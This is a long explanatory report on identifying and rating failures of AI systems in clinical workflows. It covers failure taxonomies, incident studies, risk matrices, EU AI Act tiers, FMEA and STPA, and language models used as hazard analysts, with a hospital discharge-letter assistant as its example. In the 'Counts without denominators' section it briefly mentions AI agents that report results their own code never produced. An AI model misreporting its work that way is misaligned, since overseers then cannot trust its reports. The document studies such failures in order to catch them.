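*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) provides a list that is easier to apply to a single assistant. It divides 15 failure modes into three groups of five: reasoning failures, such as hallucination and overconfidence; input and context failures, such as ambiguous prompts and lost context; and system and operational failures, such as broken tools and output that violates business rules.

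Vinay based the list on published literature and her own synthesis. She coded no records and ran no agreement test. Nine of the 15 entries cite Cemri and colleagues, so agreement between the two lists is hardly independent confirmation. Still, the list includes some failures that MAST leaves out, such as the drop in quality, which triggers no alert, when an organisation saves money by using a weaker model or a shorter context.

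### Workplace incidents and minor design errors

Traces and bug reports rarely record how a failure affected people. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) started with harmful incidents instead. They took 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports, and used a language model to pick out the 286 that happened at work. They could link 214 of these to 93 specific job tasks, such as gathering legal research.

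They also asked 202 workers what sort of AI system they would want for each task, using 12 pairs of opposite traits such as "imaginative" and "practical". They then used a language model to judge from the news reports whether the system had shown the unwanted trait, and whether the incident would have happened without that trait. By this test, a mismatch between the system and what workers wanted contributed to 179 of the 214 incidents (83.6%). In law, the typical mismatch was an imaginative system that invented references when lawyers wanted a practical one. In human resources, it was often a fast system that gave no explanations. Amazon's software for managing delivery drivers, for example, penalised them for delays caused by traffic and weather.

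The 83.6% figure warrants some caution. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of the affected tasks, was between the "basic" system in use and the "precise" one workers wanted. Almost any system that makes a mistake will look insufficiently precise afterwards, and few workers would ask for less precision, so the test was likely to find this mismatch in most incidents.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers' design choices, although their counts (293 of 378) give 78%. They base this on a survey of 197 US developers' stated preferences, which is weak evidence of what the builders of the systems in the news had intended. A hospital can still learn from the study that ordinary design choices, such as favouring speed over explanation, belong on its list.

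### Prompts for the discharge letter

A team can go through these lists one entry at a time and ask where each failure could occur in its own workflow, what it would look like there, and who would notice. For the discharge assistant, the questions might include:

| Recorded failure | Source | Question for the ward |
|---|---|---|
| External tool fails | Li and colleagues | If the record system is down, does the assistant stop, or does it use yesterday's copy? |
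| Badly formatted input | Li and colleagues | Could it read "2,5 mg" as 25 mg? |
| Not asking for clarification | Cemri and colleagues | If two notes give different doses, does it choose one without telling the doctor? |
| Checking too little | Cemri and colleagues | Does the automatic check compare the doses, or only confirm that there is a drug list? |
| Cost-driven degradation | Vinay | Would anyone tell the ward if the vendor switched to a cheaper model? |
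| Fast instead of explainable | De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues | Does the draft show which note each dose came from? |

Some entries need to be adapted before use. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts MAST to a single agent by dropping modes such as "disobeying the assigned role" and treating breakdowns in communication as information lost between steps. For the letter, "withholding information" would mean that the assistant reads a warning in the record but leaves it out of the draft. The team can then give each plausible answer its own row in the FMEA or build a scenario around it.

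Failure B, the outdated record, is hard to find with any of these questions, because developers on GitHub never see what happens on a ward. But the hospital's own error reports may well contain cases from before it had an AI assistant. Most of the workflow is older than the assistant, and staff can forget to update a record no matter who writes the letter.

### Counts without denominators

A list of recorded failures always looks as though it could rank them, since some entries have hundreds of cases and others have one. But the number of records depends on three things:

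recorded failures = times the task was done × failure rate × share of failures that someone notices and records

Most collections record failures but not how many times people used the systems, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues found that imaginative systems began to cause incidents after 2022. Such systems may have become more dangerous, or many more people may have started using them. For the same reason, Li and colleagues warn against reading their own counts as rates.

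The last term can be just as misleading. A log of doctors' corrections to the discharge letters would contain copying mistakes but no outdated doses. Failure B would therefore seem never to happen, although it causes most of the wrong doses in the illustrative fault tree.

AI systems make this problem worse because many of their failures look like success. *MAESTRO* (2026) notes that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without an error signal, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes agents that report results their own code never produced. Even close reading misses some failures. When two people rechecked 45 labelled traces for *MASIF* (2026), they found 21 more.

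Records of failed runs should also be compared with records of successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,211 debates in which AI agents reached a wrong answer and 500 that ended correctly. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups (35%), but agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates and only 8% of successful ones. Step repetition, the most frequent mode in MAST, may be mostly harmless. When *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to another system, one model repeated steps in 71% of its failed runs and 59% of its successful ones.

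A hospital can avoid some of these problems by keeping its own records. It would need to count all the letters, not just the bad ones, and check a random sample against the consultant's intentions, including letters nobody has complained about. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a follow-up to MAST, makes a similar case for deriving each system's list of failures from its own traces. Building up these records takes time, though, and an update to the model can make the old counts obsolete. The hospital also has to decide which failures to guard against before the first AI-drafted letter goes out, when it has no counts for the assistant.

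## The case for qualitative risk labels

A hospital with no error counts for its AI assistant can still label it "high risk" before sending the first letter, and require a senior doctor to approve its use. Regulators, auditors and managers rely on such labels because they have many AI uses to sort and little time for each.

Suppose a hospital receives 40 requests to use AI in a year. Nealon and colleagues spent 30 hours in meetings on the FMEA of one radiotherapy tool. Forty analyses of that size would take 1,200 hours, and much of that time would go to uses that are very unlikely to hurt anyone, such as summarising meeting minutes. A manager with a short list of questions could probably assign risk labels to all 40 in a few days, without any failure data.

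Labels are also easy to challenge. A nurse or a patient representative can object to "low", but few would feel able to dispute a risk priority number of 288. That number also looks more exact than it is. If a second team raised the occurrence score for an outdated record from 4 to 5, the number would rise to 360. Most decisions have only a few possible outcomes. If the hospital can let a ward go ahead, refer the request to a committee or refuse it, three labels are enough.

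### Tiers by type of use

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four tiers. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* gives the Act's guiding rule as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules".

| Tier | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Software that makes fake intimate images of real people without their consent | A ban, in this case from 2 December 2026 |
| High | Many systems used in hiring | Duties such as risk management and human oversight |
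| Limited | Systems that generate text or images | Transparency duties |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Few or no duties |

According to *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Lawmakers estimated both in advance when they wrote the lists of high-risk uses, so an organisation mostly has to check whether its use is listed rather than make those estimates itself.

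The high-risk duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products regulated by the laws in Annex I.

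Drafting a discharge letter doesn't obviously belong in Annex III, which covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration. Annex I is the more likely route to a high-risk classification, because it includes the EU's law on medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for this route. The AI system must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, usually a check by an outside body. The guidelines don't settle whether a drafting tool qualifies. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* notes that they do not specify types of device.

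Much therefore depends on the purpose that the vendor states in its instructions and sales material:

- If the assistant is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, its label is "high-risk". From 2 August 2028 the duties include risk management, quality management and human oversight.
- If it is only a writing aid and medical device law doesn't apply, it is probably not high-risk. The vendor may still have transparency duties because the tool generates text. The vendor and the hospital must also support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty that still applies after the Omnibus, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

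A draft letter could contain the same wrong dose with or without a "high-risk" label, so a hospital shouldn't treat a missing label as evidence that the task is safe.

The tier sometimes depends on what happens when the AI fails. Under the Commission's draft, software that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently counts as a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating does not, because a malfunction would at worst cause discomfort or a higher bill. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, but Orrick reports that systems whose failure would endanger health still qualify. The Commission lists "failure modes and effects" among the key evidence for this test, so in these cases someone has to analyse the failures before anyone can assign the label.

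### Severity and likelihood

A risk matrix is a grid with a risk label for each combination of severity category and likelihood category. Each side typically has three to eight bands, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*. A team can define the bands in words, with rough guides such as "once per year on one site", or as numerical ranges.

The US military standard MIL-STD-882E has four severity categories. Slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, show this example of its matrix:

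| | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic (1) | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical (2) | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal (3) | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible (4) | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Khlaaf adapts the severity categories to AI. Catastrophic harm includes death and permanent total disability, and critical harm includes consequential errors that affect many people. The third category covers injuries or consequential errors that affect a few people, and the fourth covers those that cause no long-term harm. She combines the severity number and the likelihood letter into a hazard risk index, which MIL-STD-882E now calls a risk assessment code. For example, she assigns 2B (critical and probable) to the hazard of a skin cancer classifier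 missing cancers in non-white patients because its training data underrepresented them.

In the illustrative fault tree, the pharmacy dispenses 11.6 wrong doses per 10,000 letters, which is just inside Khlaaf's range for "occasional", between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. A severe bleed can kill, so a team that rates the worst plausible outcome would choose 1C, which is "high" in the matrix, while a team that rates a more typical injury to one patient would choose 3C, which is "medium". The hospital has to decide which outcome to rate before anyone starts, or the label will depend on who does the rating.

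Khlaaf's procedure then requires the team to propose mitigations, recalculate the index and repeat this until no undesirable risk remains. A hospital could also require, for instance, that only the medical director may accept a risk that stays "high".

### Influence and consequence

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, replace the two sides of the matrix. One side is the AI's influence, meaning how much weight its output has in a decision compared with other evidence. The other is the consequence of a wrong decision, which takes in the severity of the harm, its probability, and the chance of detecting the error before it does harm. They adapted the grid from an engineering standard on computer models for medical devices:

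| | Low influence | Medium influence | High influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low consequence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |
| Medium consequence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| High consequence | Medium | Medium-high | High |

Each label corresponds to a form of human oversight. At "high", people keep primary authority and the AI only supports their decisions (human-in-command). At "medium" to "medium-high", a person approves each output before anyone acts on it (human-in-the-loop). At "low" to "medium", the AI works by itself while people monitor it and step in when something looks wrong (human-on-the-loop). "Medium" appears in the last two ranges, so an organisation has to decide which form of oversight to use at that level.

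Kandikatla and Radeljić work through three cases. Software that recommends whether to approve a bank loan has high influence and high consequence, so a loan officer must make the final decision. Predictions of which students will struggle are rated "medium-high", and a teacher or counsellor reviews them before acting. Automated scheduling of patients' appointments is rated "low" to "medium", because a mistake is inconvenient but unlikely to injure anyone. Staff only monitor the scheduling.

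For the discharge letter, the consequence is high because a wrong dose can do serious harm and may go unnoticed. The influence is arguably medium, since the doctor also has the record. That makes the task "medium-high", and a doctor must approve every letter. But when the doctor signs after a glance, the letter depends almost entirely on the draft, so the influence and the label both become high. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend adjusting oversight as conditions change, so the hospital would have to notice when doctors stop reading the drafts.

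One advantage of the framework is that it leads directly to a duty. For this task, though, it prescribes a check that the hospital already has and that almost never catches an outdated record. Because the framework also treats detectability as part of consequence, a team that sees only "high consequence" can't tell whether to make the error less harmful or easier to notice. The three cases are illustrations, and Kandikatla and Radeljić did not test whether different people would give the same task the same label.

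### Systems, tasks and failure modes

People can label a whole system, a task or a single failure mode, and each kind of label helps with a different decision.

| Labelled item | Example | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| System | "This product is high-risk under the AI Act" | What the vendor must do to sell it, and what the hospital must do to use it |
| Task | "Drafting discharge letters is medium-high" | How deeply to analyse the task and who must approve it |
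| Failure mode | "An outdated record is medium-high, a copying mistake is medium" | Which repair to make first |

Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that risk arises only when someone uses an AI system for a particular decision. The same language model could schedule appointments in one hospital department and draft drug lists in another. A single risk label for both uses would either burden the schedulers with needless approvals or leave the drug lists with too little oversight.

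The hospital can use a task's label to decide how much effort to spend analyzing the task. It might decide that a "low" task needs only a page of prompt questions, while a "medium-high" task needs an FMEA and perhaps a fault tree. The label doesn't help the hospital then choose between paying for a better model and having the consultant confirm each drug list, because the copying mistake (failure A) and the outdated record (failure B) belong to the same task and would get the same label.

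To choose between the repairs, the team has to label each failure separately, perhaps with the influence-and-consequence grid. The doctor has a fair chance of catching a copying mistake, so its consequence might drop to medium, while that of an outdated record stays high. If both have medium influence, the copying mistake is "medium" and the outdated record "medium-high", so the team would fix the outdated record first.

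Problems arise when people use a label made for one purpose for another. In the fault tree, copying mistakes lead to 3.6 wrong doses per 10,000 letters and outdated records to 8. Each is below 1 in 1,000, so in the military matrix each would drop from "occasional" to "remote", and from "high" to "serious". A manager who looked only at these two labels might conclude that nothing about the letters is "high", although the two failures together still are. The labels are also equal, so they give no reason to fix the record first. (Ties like this are part of a wider mathematical case against risk matrices.)

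### The conditions under which a label holds

Khlaaf's main condition is that people assess risk within a defined operational envelope. She borrows the idea from automated driving, where engineers specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. She argues that a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to assess them all, and that each intended use needs its own assessment.

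Her template has a field for each part of the envelope, and assessors must consider every field even if they see no risk there. A shortened entry for failure B might be:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The record lacks a change of dose |
| Trigger | The consultant gives the change aloud and nobody enters it |
| Application | Human health: discharge letters for adults on two wards |
| Users | A doctor who compares the draft with the record |
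| Vector (where the problem enters) | Input data |
| Protected characteristic | Age, if older patients' doses change more often |
| Assets | Patient records |
| Effect | The patient takes twice the intended dose |
| Hazard risk index | 1D |

The users field needs more detail than "human in the loop". Khlaaf lists nine roles such a person might have, from correcting the system to being a "warm body", and warns that vagueness about the role obscures the risk. In this entry, the doctor's check clearly can't catch the hazard.

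The envelope also determines when the label expires. The old label no longer applies if the hospital extends the assistant to a children's ward, where doses often depend on weight, or gives it permission to write to the record. Without a written envelope, staff could easily keep using a "medium" label that someone assigned to a narrower task.

### Evidence for the word "unlikely"

Khlaaf also says that determining the probability of failures in AI-based systems is an open problem. Software doesn't wear out at a measurable rate, as defenders of STPA also point out, and developers design how a machine-learning model learns but not what it learns. She therefore considers FMEA and similar hardware methods unsuitable for measuring the safety of AI systems. Analysts of ordinary software have a related problem. An NDIA presentation explains that they typically assign software failure a probability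 of 1 in fault trees.

A risk matrix needs a likelihood, and "remote" is a claim about frequency, just as a percentage is. If nobody knows how often a model fails, people who prefer labels can object to the claim that it miscopies 0.6% of doses, but the same objection applies to calling that error "remote". A word is harder to prove wrong than a number because it is vaguer, but that doesn't make it better supported. People also differ widely in what they take "unlikely" to mean.

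The objection has less force for a narrow task such as copying doses, where the hospital can count mistakes in test drafts, but a reassuring label requires many test letters. As with Kisling and colleagues' scans, if the hospital found no mistakes in 500 letters, the true rate could still be around 0.6%, which is "occasional" on Khlaaf's scale. The hospital would need about 3,000 letters without a mistake to call copying mistakes "remote" with the usual 95% confidence. Even then, the label would hold only for similar records and the same version of the model.

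A team without such counts can write "unknown" in the likelihood column and treat the failure as frequent until it has evidence. It can also leave likelihood out, as MIL-STD-882E does for software. Analysts instead sort the software by how much control it has, into five categories from "autonomous" to "no safety impact", and the resulting index determines how thoroughly they must examine it. The discharge assistant would probably count as "influential", one step above "no safety impact", because people decide what to do with its drafts. An agent that changed prescriptions by itself would be "autonomous".

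At the most demanding level, analysts examine the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Khlaaf points out that many techniques for gaining confidence in ordinary software, such as analysing its code, don't transfer to machine-learning models. For an AI agent, most of that effort would have to go into testing its behaviour and restricting what it can do.

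## Does any method find all the failures that matter?

Scores, labels and checks all depend on a list of failures, because nobody plans a check for a failure that isn't on the list. No method can prove that the list is complete. A team that finds no more failures may only have run out of ideas. Even if it has filled in every row or answered every guide word, there may be failures that those rows and guide words don't cover.

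The length of a list is also a poor guide to its completeness. *Healthcare Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a review of 163 articles, reports lists of 1 to 388 failure modes, with an average of about 63. The number depends on the size of the process and how finely the team divides it, since "wrong dose" could be one row or ten. Comparing a list with another team's list or a record of what later went wrong is more informative.

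### Two hospital teams and three years of incidents

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, made both comparisons possible for a process without any AI. In 2009 they recruited two teams, each with several professions, from two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust. The teams separately carried out an FMEA on how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises how far the results overlapped:

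| | Team 1 | Team 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |

The teams also disagreed about which five failures were most important. Together they found about 83 different failures, and each team found only 60% of them.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many failures neither team found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next catch. The same formula works for two lists, if the teams work independently and every failure is equally easy to find:

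estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) / failures on both lists

Here the estimate is 50 × 50 / 17, or about 147 failures, of which about 64 would be on neither list. The assumptions are doubtful, though. Some failures are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The teams may also have described the same failure differently, which hides some of the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

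A larger overlap isn't necessarily reassuring. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two teams analyse how a hospital in Colombo dispenses medicines. The teams listed 48 and 42 failure modes, and the paper's table shows 24 in common, a larger overlap than in the English hospitals. The paper also gives the number in common as 69, which can't be right because it exceeds either team's total. But all 13 participants were pharmacists from one department, and the same researcher led both teams' discussions, so the teams could easily have missed the same failures.

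Shebl and colleagues then compared the English teams' lists with the trust's own incident database. Over three years, 22 reported incidents involved the two antibiotics and fell within the scope of the analysis. Thirteen were of a type the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although staff reported them more often than any other failure.

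An omitted dose is a fairly obvious failure, and the teams had mapped the process well. A researcher who followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks recorded the same main steps. Perhaps the teams missed it because they thought about how someone could give a drug wrongly and forgot that someone might not give it at all. HAZOP's guide word "no" would have prompted them to consider this, as would STPA's question about needed control actions that nobody gives.

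The comparison used only 22 incidents from the database, so the share of incident types that the teams had covered could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The database is also incomplete, because staff report few of the things that go wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which a reporting system picked up only about 6% of the harmful events found by reviewing patients' records. The comparison therefore shows that the lists had gaps, but not how large they were.

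The teams' severity and probability scores didn't correlate significantly with the ratings in the database either. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it sounds, because the correlation for probability was 0.77, and a correlation that high fails a significance test only when there are very few cases.

A team that analyses an AI-assisted workflow will probably leave similar gaps, because it has to fill in the same worksheet from memory and imagination. The teams above missed a common failure in work that hospital staff do every day, so a team may well do worse with a tool that none of its members has used. But software is easier to test than a ward. A hospital could run its discharge assistant on old records and find omissions that nobody had imagined, though this would not reveal outdated entries in the records themselves.

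### The first list after a year of use

A radiotherapy department in Würzburg, Germany, checked its FMEA in this way for a workflow that does include AI. Its treatment machine takes a new scan at each session, and the software outlines the organs and tumour area and proposes a plan adapted to the patient's anatomy that day. Before treating anyone, the department listed 122 failure modes, using what staff had learnt in training and test runs. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* (Wegener, Käthner and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened over the next year and about 400 adaptive treatment sessions.

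Staff could use any hospital computer to report anything irregular, including mistakes that someone caught in time. They made 126 reports. Many described failures that the first analysis had anticipated, which is a point in its favour, but others described new ones. For example, a tumour area that just fitted the machine's field on the planning scan could be too long for it on the day of treatment, and the software couldn't then extend the field. A few accidental clicks could also make the software keep a structure's original shape when it should have recalculated the shape from each new scan.

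The team then merged similar failure modes, dropped some that no longer seemed relevant and added others from the reports, which left 111. The ranking changed more than the list did. Only seven of the new top 20 had been in the first top 20. Eleven had ranked lower, and two hadn't been on the list. The team had changed its scoring scale between the two rankings, so some of this movement may not be due to experience.

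The two new entries came from steps the department had added to the workflow. The machine's software didn't pass the delivered dose to the department's record system, so staff had to record each session by hand. They could forget, or try to correct a missed entry the next day and end up with the wrong number of sessions on record. The first list could hardly have included these mistakes, because the steps didn't exist yet. Any safeguard a hospital adds to its discharge workflow will likewise bring possible failures that its first list could hardly have included. If the consultant has to confirm each drug list, for example, someone should ask what happens when the consultant is away.

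Nearly half of the irregularities arose in ordinary, non-adaptive treatments on the same machine, mainly because staff had to import those plans by hand. Wegener and colleagues suggest that new users of the machine also consider analysing this ordinary workflow. Failures can move into the routine work around a new AI tool, even though teams understandably concentrate on the part that uses the AI.

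### What FMEA and STPA each add

If two teams using the same method produce such different lists, a second method might seem a better way to fill the gaps. Analysts combine FMEA and STPA because FMEA focuses on the parts of a process, and STPA on how those parts control and inform each other. In the discharge example, STPA's question about timing led to the signature that came too early, while the FMEA's detection column drew attention to how hard an outdated record is to notice.

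Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, asked 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine-learning systems at six companies for their first reactions to both methods. The researchers conclude that either method could usefully structure this work, but that companies which develop products quickly would have trouble fitting it in. They regard the two as complementary. First reactions can't show which method finds more failures, and the researchers call for studies of how well such methods work.

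Later studies have mostly applied one method or the other. For example, the PHASE study adapted STPA for systems such as the sepsis warning, while Schmitt and colleagues adapted FMEA for the development of machine-learning models. Different people analysed different systems, so the results can't show how much of any difference is due to the method.

To find out, researchers would need several teams for each method, all working on the same system for the same number of hours. Other experts could then judge the pooled failures without knowing which team found them. The English antibiotic teams shared only 17 of about 83 failures while using the same method, so with only one team per method, a difference of that size between an FMEA team and an STPA team could be due to the people rather than the methods.

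### Language models as hazard analysts

A hospital that can't spare a second team might ask a language model to extend its list of failure modes. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) tried this on the Radiation Planning Assistant in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*. Human teams had already analysed the assistant twice, and the larger analysis had produced 290 failure modes.

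Medical physicists, software developers and quality engineers each chose one of four models and prompted it in their own way. Some gave it the user manual, and others asked about particular dangers such as data handling. This produced 190 suggested failure modes. The team rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant to the workflow and removed 67 duplicates. The remaining 79 were not in the earlier analyses.

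Seventy-nine additions to such a thorough list is a lot, but most of them were minor. When the experts scored them, only three exceeded the threshold of 125:

| Failure mode | RPN |
|---|---|
| A user skips the manual quality check, assuming that the software or a colleague has covered it | 360 |
| Everyone leaves the responsibility to someone else | 256 |
| Nobody has the job of checking the contours | 192 |

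All three concern who is responsible for checking, and they would also apply to the discharge letter. Whether the top one is new is debatable. The earlier analysis already included quality checks that nobody performed, but Nair and colleagues count theirs separately because it results from confusion about roles instead of too much trust in the automated plan. Two groups of users in South Africa found several of the highest-ranked failures plausible, although they hadn't encountered most of them and had safeguards against some.

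The study had no comparison group, so the same experts might have found just as many new failures if they had spent the time on a third analysis without a model. The models also helped little in deciding which failures mattered most. They scored 0.53 on a measure of how well their ordering of failures matched the experts', where random ordering would score 0.5.

Other studies test whether models can reproduce what experts have already written. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, gave models diagrams of car systems and had them fill in an FMEA. The models identified signals and sorted components with 92% accuracy, and their severity, occurrence and detection scores were 70% to 90% accurate. They couldn't reliably propose new ways to detect a failure, and poorly drawn diagrams made the results worse.

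These figures measure agreement with a version that experts validated, so they can't show whether the models would find a failure that the experts overlooked. A model that starts from a diagram also depends on what someone drew.

Models may also describe a failure without the details that make it dangerous. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from the car industry, all about a car that accelerates when it shouldn't, and tested nine models on 1,000 of them. Given the failure and a driving situation, each model had to describe what could happen and who was at risk. Every model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk when the prompt included a few worked examples, but none scored above 0.20 for describing the chain of events that leads to the hazard.

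Wu and colleagues trace many of these errors to missing context. In one case, the experts described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model's output left out both the slope and the distance. A similar output for the discharge letter would include "wrong dose in the draft" but leave out that the draft and the record agree, the detail that makes the doctor's check useless.

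The models did worse at rating the risk. They had to judge how often the situation arises, how bad the harm would be, and how easily the driver or others could avoid it, which together determine a safety class. The best model scored 0.26 out of a possible 1 on a measure that gives every class equal weight, while a simple set of hand-written rules scored 0.17.

The models often chose the wrong safety class because they misjudged how easily people could avoid the harm. In one example, someone was crossing the road 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts considered this fairly easy to control, but the model gave it the worst rating for control, which raised the safety class from B to D, the highest. Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them more likely to underrate hazards, which is a more dangerous error. They put 41% of the cases that belonged in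 classes A to C into the lowest category, which requires no special safety measures, compared with 15% without the written reasoning.

Because every case came with its failure mode, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find new ones. *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic* (Clegg, McDermid and Habli, 2024) tested a related skill, working out how failures combine, by having a version of GPT-4 build fault trees. The model could trace the effects of a shared cause, such as a loss of power, but its reasoning about failure logic was weak, and further instructions didn't fix this. Clegg and colleagues still thought that "fast but flawed" analysis could save time. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so newer models may do better.

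Ordinary software can stop a model from skipping cases by listing the ones it has to consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool built this way. For every control action, the software creates four slots, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't leave out the possibility that, for example, a signature comes too early.

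This guarantees that the tool considers all four types for every control action on the diagram. But the model draws the diagram, and if it leaves out the consultant, the software creates no slots for the consultant's decisions. Models from five companies each analysed a car's emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing. The average number of unsafe control actions listed per system ranged from 45 to 183, depending on the model. The longer lists may be more complete or just more repetitive. No safety engineers analysed the same systems for comparison, so there is no way to tell.

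Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse itself, to see whether it would find the eight safeguards they had derived for tools of this kind, such as keeping a log of every call to the model. Two strong models found all eight between them, while two weaker ones found three. Stricter instructions seemed to help the models find more safeguards in an early run, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under controlled settings.

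For now, a model seems most useful for suggesting failures for people to examine. Those people need to know the workflow, because a model can describe a wrong dose fluently and still leave out the only detail that matters.

### Useful lists and when to stop

People who use these methods can reply that they don't need a complete list of failures. A hospital wants to know what to change, and one change often protects against many failures. For example, having the consultant confirm the drug list catches a dose change that nobody entered. It would also catch one that somebody entered for the wrong patient or that the software failed to save, even if the team had thought only of the missing entry.

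*Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a review, provides some support for this. It describes a study in which groups identified 102 risks by asking "what if" questions, and the top 20 recommendations covered about 75% of the estimated risk. That estimate includes only the risks on the list. The antibiotic teams' lists covered only 59% of the reported incidents. If a list covers 59% of what goes wrong, and listed and unlisted failures do equal harm, then recommendations that cover 75% of the listed risk cover about 44% of the total risk.

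The reply works best when the unlisted failures resemble the listed ones, and it fails when an unlisted failure needs a different safeguard. A consultant who confirms the drug list in the record won't notice that the assistant left a drug out of the draft, and neither will a doctor who checks only the drugs in the draft. A hospital that hadn't thought of omissions could therefore do both checks carefully and still send patients home without a drug they need.

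A team can look for gaps of this kind before it stops:

- Ask a second team, with different professions and a different facilitator, to make its own list before seeing the first. Someone then has to match the entries by meaning. When Tetteh and colleagues compared lists from different models, matching by shared words found far fewer matches than matching by meaning.
- Use a second method with different prompts. After an FMEA, the team could go through the guide words and the STPA questions for the most important steps. This needs its own time. In a time-limited exercise described in *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, groups of radiotherapy staff mainly listed failures that are common in routine practice.
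- Put the hospital's incident reports aside until the list is finished, then count how many of them fit it. If 60 reports in a row fit, up to about 5% of reported incidents could still be of a type that isn't on the list. Failures that nobody notices or reports could be missing entirely.

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) combined two of these checks. They applied a healthcare version of FMEA and a structured "what if" method to the same clinic for patients on blood-thinning drugs, then compared the results with each other and with risks that others had identified from past problems.

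As with STPA scenarios, the team can reasonably stop when the new failures these checks find need no new safeguards. If even one needs a safeguard that nobody had considered, as an omitted drug might, the team should look for similar failures.

Stopping is only temporary, because the workflow will change. Shebl and colleagues point out that new guidelines, new technology and the rotation of junior doctors soon make an FMEA out of date. An update to the AI model can do the same. The hospital could set a date for the next review when it finishes the first one, and record irregularities until then. Reviews take a lot of time. The Würzburg team spent around 100 hours on its review and estimates that the preparation took about another 100.

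## Will anyone notice the failure?

A hospital with a good list of failures will still send out wrong doses unless someone catches them when they happen. As a conditional probability, detectability is:

detectability = P(this check catches the failure in time, given that the failure has occurred)

"This check" means a particular check under working conditions, such as a doctor reviewing a letter with eleven more to sign before lunch. "In time" excludes errors caught too late, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist spots only when the patient comes back for more tablets. The condition at the end matters because errors are rare. In the illustrative fault tree, about 1 draft in 100 has a wrong dose, so a doctor who signed every letter unread would be right about 99% of the time without catching any of the wrong doses.

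A check works only if there is a signal to find, someone looks for it, and they recognise it:

P(caught) = P(signal) × P(someone looks, given a signal) × P(they recognise it, given that they look)

When the model miscopies a dose (failure A), the doctor always has a signal, because the draft differs from the record. If the doctor compares the doses in 80% of letters and spots the difference in 87.5% of those, the check catches 1 × 0.8 × 0.875 = 70% of copying mistakes, as in the fault tree. When the record is out of date (failure B), the doctor has no signal, and checking longer or more carefully won't produce one.

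| What is missing | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| A signal | The draft and the record both give the old dose | Information from elsewhere, such as the consultant |
| Someone who looks | The doctor signs after a glance | More time, or fewer letters per doctor |
| Recognition | The doctor sees that a drug is missing but assumes the consultant stopped it | Knowledge of the patient, or a clearer display |

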